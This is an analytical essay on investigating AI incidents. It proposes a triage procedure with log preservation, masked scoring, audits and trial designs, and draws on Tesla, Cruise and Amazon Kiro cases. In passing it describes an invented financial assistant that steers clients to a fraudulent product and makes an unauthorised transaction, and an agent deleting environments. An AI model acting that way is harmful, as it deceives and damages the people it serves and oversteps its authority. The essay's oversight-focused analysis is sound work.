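Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that the conclusions investigators can draw depend first on the evidence they can obtain. White-box access gives them the model itself and its training data, grey-box access gives them the logs, instructions and tool records from its use, and black-box access gives them only inputs, outputs and other external behaviour. In practice, investigators may have a mixture, such as logs without the standing instructions.

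They illustrate this with an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm using it can search its logs for a malicious instruction or a corrupted document, but cannot inspect the model. The model's developer can check whether someone tampered with the training data. A regulator with only the assistant's outputs must probe its behaviour or build a substitute model, and can be much less confident in its conclusions. If the regulator also learned that an employee had given the assistant too much authority, that mistake would be much easier to prove than tampered training data, so the regulator might reasonably name it as the cause even if the training data was also at fault.

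For the Kiro disruption, Amazon presumably had at least grey-box access. If another company supplied the underlying model, Amazon might have needed that company's help to investigate further. The public had less than black-box access because the published accounts omit the engineer's instructions and Kiro's full output.

An outside researcher could still buy access to Kiro, build 100 disposable environments with the same kind of problem, give the agent a broad role in each, and count how many it deleted. If it deleted none, the deletion rate under those conditions would probably be below about 3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. But the result would be weak evidence about what happened in December 2025 if Amazon had changed Kiro since, or if its engineers had used different settings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify unannounced changes as a general problem with black-box investigations,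 because providers can update a system without telling anyone and investigators have no established way to verify which version they are testing.

Twenty deletions in 100 trials would be more informative. It would be hard to maintain that the tool made no difference unless engineers given the same task chose deletion nearly as often. Amazon could reply that the trials did not reproduce its setup, but it would have to disclose that setup to support the claim.

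## Triage criteria that resist the bias

A procedure for resisting plausible human-error explanations has to start before anyone has an explanation, because a triage rule cannot recover a log that a company has already deleted. The procedure could have six parts. In the table, "tested" means researchers have measured the effect somewhere, "borrowed" means another field already does it, and "new" means neither.

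| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Save the logs before naming a cause | Borrowed from EU law on AI incidents |
| Score severity, novelty and potential for learning before seeing who erred | Borrowed from forensic laboratories and accident investigators |
| Ask three separate questions about the system's part | New |
| Close a case as human error only on evidence about the system, and otherwise code it "system not examined" | New, though a British regulator already records decisions not to investigate |
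| Pool similar human errors by system and version | Borrowed from finance and road safety, and tried on ten AI incidents |
| Audit a random share of closed cases | Tested in simulations with past tax data |

Nobody has tried the whole procedure on AI incidents, so it may turn out no better than ordinary triage.

### Saving the evidence first

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* contains a version of the first rule. After reporting a serious incident, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The duty covers high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for those systems. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the rules will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to systems built into products from August 2028.

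The restriction begins only once the provider has reported, and a provider that blames the user may never report. A stricter rule would require the company to save its records as soon as it learns of harm or a near miss, before anyone records a cause. Sidhu and colleagues describe what investigators need: how people used the system, what an agent did, any changes to its task or permissions, and organisational records such as design changes and approvals. They also warn that attackers can sometimes identify people from pseudonymised logs. Deleting the logs after a set date would limit that risk, but the date has to fall after the random audit for the period so that auditors can still examine the cases they select.

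### Scoring before seeing who erred

For the invented highway crash, a case manager would prepare two files. The first would record that a car with driver assistance on hit a stationary truck without braking, that the air bags deployed, and that the driver had a sore wrist, along with the car's software version. The second would cover the phone and the driver's admission. A screener would score the incident from the first file and submit the scores before opening the second.

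In linear sequential unmasking, forensic examiners start with the evidence itself, then receive other relevant information in an order that puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant items first (*Evaluating the validity of testimony*). They can revise their first analysis but should document any changes (*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*). The fingerprint unit described in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* works this way. Its examiners cannot see names, and they see the reference print only after analysing the mark from the scene.

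The method would hide less from triage staff, because a crash into a plainly visible truck already implies that the driver did not react. The first file can hide the phone and the confession but not the lapse itself. The case manager might also reveal the hidden details when preparing the file. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* describes the same problem in medicine, where a committee may not know which treatment a patient received but still rely on a summary by a researcher who does. The case manager would have less room to slant the file if they filled in fixed fields from the logs instead of summarising the police report. Even in forensic science, it remains unclear how investigators could apply the method when they examine a scene in person, according to *Decision-making at the crime scene*.

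Evidence that masking would improve triage is indirect. MacLean and Schael found that a fact-sorting exercise left causal judgments unchanged, and they pointed to the value of managing what investigators see. Lea and colleagues call for tests of blinding and unmasking.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a persistent counterargument that context makes forensic decisions more accurate. This is partly true here, because a driver's error can be evidence against a software fault. The screener therefore has to see the evidence of driver error eventually, but doesn't need it to judge how bad the incident could have been or how much investigators could learn.

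Several investigators already choose cases by criteria like these, without listing who made the mistake as a factor. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch considers both the harm an accident caused and the harm it narrowly avoided, according to RAIB's *Selection of and proportionality in investigation* (2017). It then asks whether the safety lessons are new, whether they are widely relevant and whether they are already obvious. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, gives low, medium or high ratings for a risk's breadth, its impact and whether anyone else has examined it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau also considers the risks of not investigating, according to ATSB's *Investigation prioritisation*.

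RAIB's guidance usefully treats severe and minor accidents differently. RAIB drops a severe accident only if staff are sure that it offers no safety lesson, and pursues a minor one only if they are sure that it does. Asking whether the lessons are obvious is riskier. In August 2017, a passenger train travelling at 60 mph struck a loaded trolley left on the track after staff had handed the line back. RAIB published a safety digest, a short account of the lessons, instead of carrying out a full investigation. It accepts that investigating such cases further might reveal "second order" deficiencies. In AI incident triage, a familiar human error should count as new if nobody has yet examined the system version involved.

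Software could help with the novelty score. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) ranks computer security incidents partly by how rare their components are across many organisations. On average, 92.8% of its top ten incidents for each organisation were right. A ranking that agrees with experts can share their blind spots, as with the hospital model that Chen and colleagues trained.

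### Three questions instead of one cause

After unmasking, the screener would answer three questions about the system, each with yes, no or unknown and the evidence for the answer:

- Did it make the human error likelier?
- Did it fail to catch the error when a feasible design would have?
- Did it make the result worse?

An incident form with one box for the cause doesn't separate whether an AI system made a human error more likely, failed to catch it, or made its result worse. A car that steers well for half an hour may have made the driver more likely to glance at a phone, and its attention check may then have missed the glance. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian made the result of someone else's crash worse.

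Where these questions come in triage matters too. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Assessors first decide whether AI was a causal factor, and discard the incident if it was not. An early and mistaken finding of user error could therefore remove an incident before anyone compared it with others. Assessors can record how confident they are, which helps, but a screener with only a police report has little basis for any confidence. Under the criteria proposed here, "unknown" would be a normal answer and would never close a case.

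### What it takes to close a case

A screener could close a case as human error only after someone had examined the system and found evidence that it was not at fault. For a crash, that might be a log showing that the driver overrode the brakes and that the car gave a timely warning. The driver's admission would not be enough, because it is evidence only about the driver. A manufacturer's statement that its device worked as designed would count if it came with the data and someone had also considered whether the design was at fault.

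Most cases would not meet this standard, and the agency would still close many of them for lack of time, using the code "system not examined". There is a partial precedent in the *Investigation* guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, which lets a senior manager decline to investigate an incident for lack of resources but says the decision should be recorded. The new code would stop researchers and screening models from counting an unexamined system as a sound one. An investigator who later notices a pattern could also use it to find cases to reopen.

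### Pooling the errors

One case of inattention is seldom strong evidence of a design fault, but fifty cases with the same software might be. EU rules require financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues adopted the idea. In their walkthrough of ten AI incidents, this let two groups of individually minor harms qualify for escalation.

Triage staff usually don't know the root cause, and grouping incidents by a guessed cause can split a pattern, as the coding of the General Motors ignition switch complaints did. It would be safer to group incidents by what the person did or failed to do, what the system was doing at the time, and the system's version. Staff can apply a label such as "Driver did not react to a stationary vehicle, version 12" without guessing why the driver didn't react.

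The agency would then compare the rate with that of an earlier version, a similar product or people doing the task without the system. Suppose drivers using version 11 had two such crashes per million hours. Version 12 has nine in its first two million hours, compared with the four expected at the earlier rate. If the underlying rate had not changed, nine or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so the agency opens a case on the whole group. The rule would also raise false alarms, about four a year on average if the agency checked 50 versions every quarter at that level.

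Data on hours of use are often unavailable, and without them a rise in reports may only mean that more people are using the product. Comparing products also fails to reveal a fault they share, as it would have for cars that did not brake for crossing traffic.

### When an investigation is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that an incident involves an AI fault, *V* the value of finding the fault and *C* the cost of a deep investigation. The expected gain is *pV* − *C*, so the agency should investigate when:

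p > C / V

If an investigation costs $50,000 and finding a fault is worth $1 million, the threshold for investigating is a 5% probability of a fault. In the earlier example with independent causes, finding a human error lowered that probability from 31% to 17%. The expected gain from investigating falls from $260,000 to $120,000, so the case moves down the queue but would still be investigated if there are enough staff. Even the 9% chance that a fault contributed to the crash would justify an investigation.

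A human error can still justify closing a case if faults are rarer than the 10% of trips assumed in that example. If faults were present on 2% of trips, the probability of a fault would be 7.8% after a crash and 3.5% once the officer found an error, so the agency would be right to close the case. At 1%, the agency would not investigate either way. With these costs and crash rates, finding an error changes the decision only if faults are present on roughly 1.3% to 2.8% of trips.

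The value of finding a fault is the hardest number to estimate. It depends on how many other people use the system, how badly a repeat could hurt them and whether the finding would lead to a repair. For a tool that one small office uses, the value might be $200,000. The threshold would then be 25%, and the fall from 31% to 17% would be enough to justify closing the case. The formula also assumes that investigators find every fault, and the threshold doubles if they find only half.

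### What limited staff do to the result

Few agencies can investigate everything above 5%. In Australian Aviation's *‘We have to get it right’* (2025), Angus Mitchell, the Australian bureau's chief commissioner, said it receives about 18,000 notifications a year. Staff reduce these to about 9,000 separate occurrences, then decide which they have the resources to investigate.

In the earlier example of 1,000 incidents, 27% of the cases without a visible human error involved a fault, compared with 17% of those with one. All 1,000 meet the threshold. But if the agency has staff for 275 investigations and every fault is equally valuable to find, it would find the most faults by choosing only from the 300 cases without a visible error. It would expect to find 73 faults that way, but it would investigate none of the 700 human-error cases, so the change in the order of cases would in effect close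 them all.

Each unopened human-error case has an expected gain of about $121,000, which is a reason to hire investigators. Until they arrive, the agency can rank cases by expected gain instead of by the probability of a fault. A human-error case with a 17% chance of a fault worth $2 million should come before one with a 27% chance of a fault worth $1 million. The severity and novelty scores therefore matter most when staff are scarce.

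Cheaper investigations could help more. ATSB's *Occurrence investigation levels* lists short investigations, in which staff interview those involved and collect documents such as the operator's or manufacturer's own inquiry. For AI incidents, a short check would need to include the system's log, or it would mostly reproduce the company's explanation. Suppose such a check costs $5,000, flags 80% of the cases with a fault and wrongly flags 10% of those without one. Checking all 700 human-error cases costs as much as 70 deep investigations and flags 154 cases, 96 of which have a fault. If the agency then investigates the flagged cases in depth and spends its remaining 51 investigations on the other group, it finds about 110 faults in total instead of 73.

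With a poor check, the agency would do worse than before. If the check wrongly flagged half the sound cases, the flagged cases would be no more likely to involve an AI fault than those without a visible error. The agency would find about 55 faults and would have wasted the money spent on the check. Nobody knows how accurate a short check of AI logs would be, so an agency should measure its accuracy on a few hundred cases before relying on it.

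### Designing the audits

The audit programme would draw cases at random from everything triage had closed, including cases coded "system not examined". It has to draw them after closure so that screeners cannot take more care with cases they know an auditor will see. The auditors should work outside the screeners' chain of command. In *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, health staff described a potential conflict of interest when line managers check an incident's severity score.

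Audits can test whether the fault rate among closed cases exceeds the 5% threshold, above which triage is closing cases worth investigating. An agency that audited 59 closures and found no faults could be 95% confident that the rate was below 5%. At $50,000 each, those audits would cost just under $3 million. If the true rate were 17%, the faults they found would be worth more than the audits cost. If it were 1%, the agency would lose about $2.4 million but learn that its closures are sound. A small agency could spread the audits over several years if the systems did not change too much in the meantime.

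Random samples contain few examples of anything rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A typical sample of 100 contains two defective items, so missing one halves the apparent detection rate. An agency can instead sample severe incidents and new versions more heavily, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

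It should audit some cases that investigators attributed to AI as well. Otherwise the programme could reveal only one kind of mistake.

### The procedure on two known cases

The fatal Tesla crash near Williston in 2016 tests these criteria on a case with an AI fault. The first file would have shown a fatal crash with Autopilot on, so a screener would have scored it high on every criterion before learning of the two drivers' errors. On the three questions, the system seems from the log to have made inattention more likely, because it kept steering while the driver hardly touched the wheel. Its warnings did not restore the driver's attention, and there is no evidence that it made the impact worse. Given these answers, a screener could not have closed the case as human error.

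But NHTSA did open this case, so the procedure would have mattered only after the agency closed it in January 2017. Under the pooling rule, NHTSA would have kept counting crashes in which drivers using Autopilot did not react to something visible. That might have led it to open its August 2021 inquiry sooner, but perhaps not by much, because companies did not have to report such crashes until June 2021.

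The human-error explanation has held up so far for the June 2026 crash into a Texas house. The driver overrode the driver-assistance system by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Triage would open this case too, because the masked file would describe a death and a car reportedly on driver assistance.

The procedure would still be slow to close the case, because someone would have to check whether using driver assistance had made it easier to confuse the pedals and whether the car's protection against pedal errors had responded. NHTSA was also investigating in July, when Campbell (2026) reported the finding in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. If the two checks found nothing, the case would close as human error, but only after someone had examined the system.

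These results are weak evidence for the procedure. Cases like Williston inspired its rules, so the rules were bound to fit them. A rule to investigate every fatal crash would have done equally well on both cases, and neither shows how the procedure handles the routine, poorly documented reports that make up most of a screener's work. The ten-incident walkthrough by Gomez and colleagues has a similar limit, because they both wrote the criteria and chose the incidents. They did find weaknesses in their criteria, such as severity scales with no good place for psychological harm. A fairer test would fix the rules in advance and give screeners early reports on unfamiliar incidents, including some that turned out to involve no fault.

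### Objections

The obvious objection is cost. If scoring a masked file took ten minutes, the Australian bureau's 9,000 occurrences would need 1,500 hours a year, or roughly one full-time employee, and preparing the files might need another. The number of deep investigations need not rise. *Safety analysis over time* argues that hospitals should do fewer and deeper analyses after a "fairly drastic" triage. Some existing work could be dropped. Staff in *Closing investigations*, for example, described having to produce 44 reports on pressure ulcers in one year, which often listed the same five or six factors. Some agencies still couldn't afford the log storage and audits, and they should probably start with the "system not examined" code, which costs almost nothing.

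Waiting for masked scores could be dangerous while a faulty system keeps running, so urgent cases should skip the masking. Gomez and colleagues similarly escalate a few kinds of incident immediately, such as a developer's loss of control over a model. Companies could also repair a system right away if they first saved the old version and its logs.

The procedure might also create the opposite bias, because screeners who routinely ask what the system did wrong may start to find something every time. People can also blame the wrong part of a system. In a review of research and practice on coding agents, Jarmak found that many apparent failures of the AI model originated elsewhere, for example in the software around it. Investigators should need evidence to record an AI fault, as they do for human error, and should still be able to record "unknown" for either the person or the system.

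This procedure decides what to investigate, and courts, employers and licensing bodies can still punish careless users, such as a driver who was reading a phone. Aviation already separates investigation from punishment. According to ATSB's *Aviation safety investigation in Australia*, the bureau does not investigate to support administrative, regulatory or criminal action. The separation is harder for an agency like NHTSA, which both investigates defects and enforces the law. A manufacturer might also publicly cite a user's punishment to suggest that its product was sound.

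The effect on reporting is harder to predict. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, believes that most accidents and near misses go unreported, often because people fear the consequences. Users might report more if the form did not begin by asking what they did wrong, but companies might report less if each report could expose a flaw in their design. Where the law requires companies to report incidents, regulators can check the reports against insurance claims and news stories and penalise omissions. Voluntary reporting has no such protection, so an agency that relies on it should track how many reports each company submits after the procedure is introduced.

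### A trial against ordinary triage

The simplest trial would randomly assign screeners to the new procedure or to ordinary triage, then audit a random sample of the cases each group closed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 12% in the share of closed cases with a fault, researchers would need about 775 audits per group. At $50,000 each, the audits would cost more than $77 million in total.

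A design that takes less work would give both groups the same reports. Researchers would collect a few thousand real incidents with saved logs, leave out any that made the news, and randomly assign screeners to the two methods. Both groups would have the same information, budget and number of deep investigations to allocate. Many of their choices would overlap. Those cases cannot affect the comparison, so researchers would need to investigate only the cases that only one group chose.

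If 30% of the cases chosen only under the new procedure contained an AI fault, compared with 15% of those chosen only under ordinary triage, investigating 118 of each would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also investigate 59 random cases that neither group of screeners chose, to estimate how many faults both methods missed. The 295 investigations would cost just under $15 million. Researchers would need more cases if screeners in the same group tended to make the same mistakes.

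The investigators must not know which group chose a case. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* cites reviews of medical trials in which assessors who knew which treatment patients received exaggerated its effect by 27% to 68%. The investigators should work from the original logs and never see the screeners' notes. Researchers should define "AI fault" before anyone opens a case file.

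To check the masking, researchers could ask screeners after the first file whether they thought a person had made a mistake, and what it was. If most guessed the details correctly, the masking did not work, and any benefit must have come from the other rules. Researchers could also record how often screeners changed their scores after opening the second file. If severity scores fell once screeners learned about a phone, that would be direct evidence of the bias, because the phone does not affect how badly the crash could have hurt someone.

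A trial on past incidents cannot show whether the procedure changes what people report. To test that, an agency with several regional offices could introduce the procedure office by office in random order over a year or two, and compare the number and detail of reports before and after each office switched.
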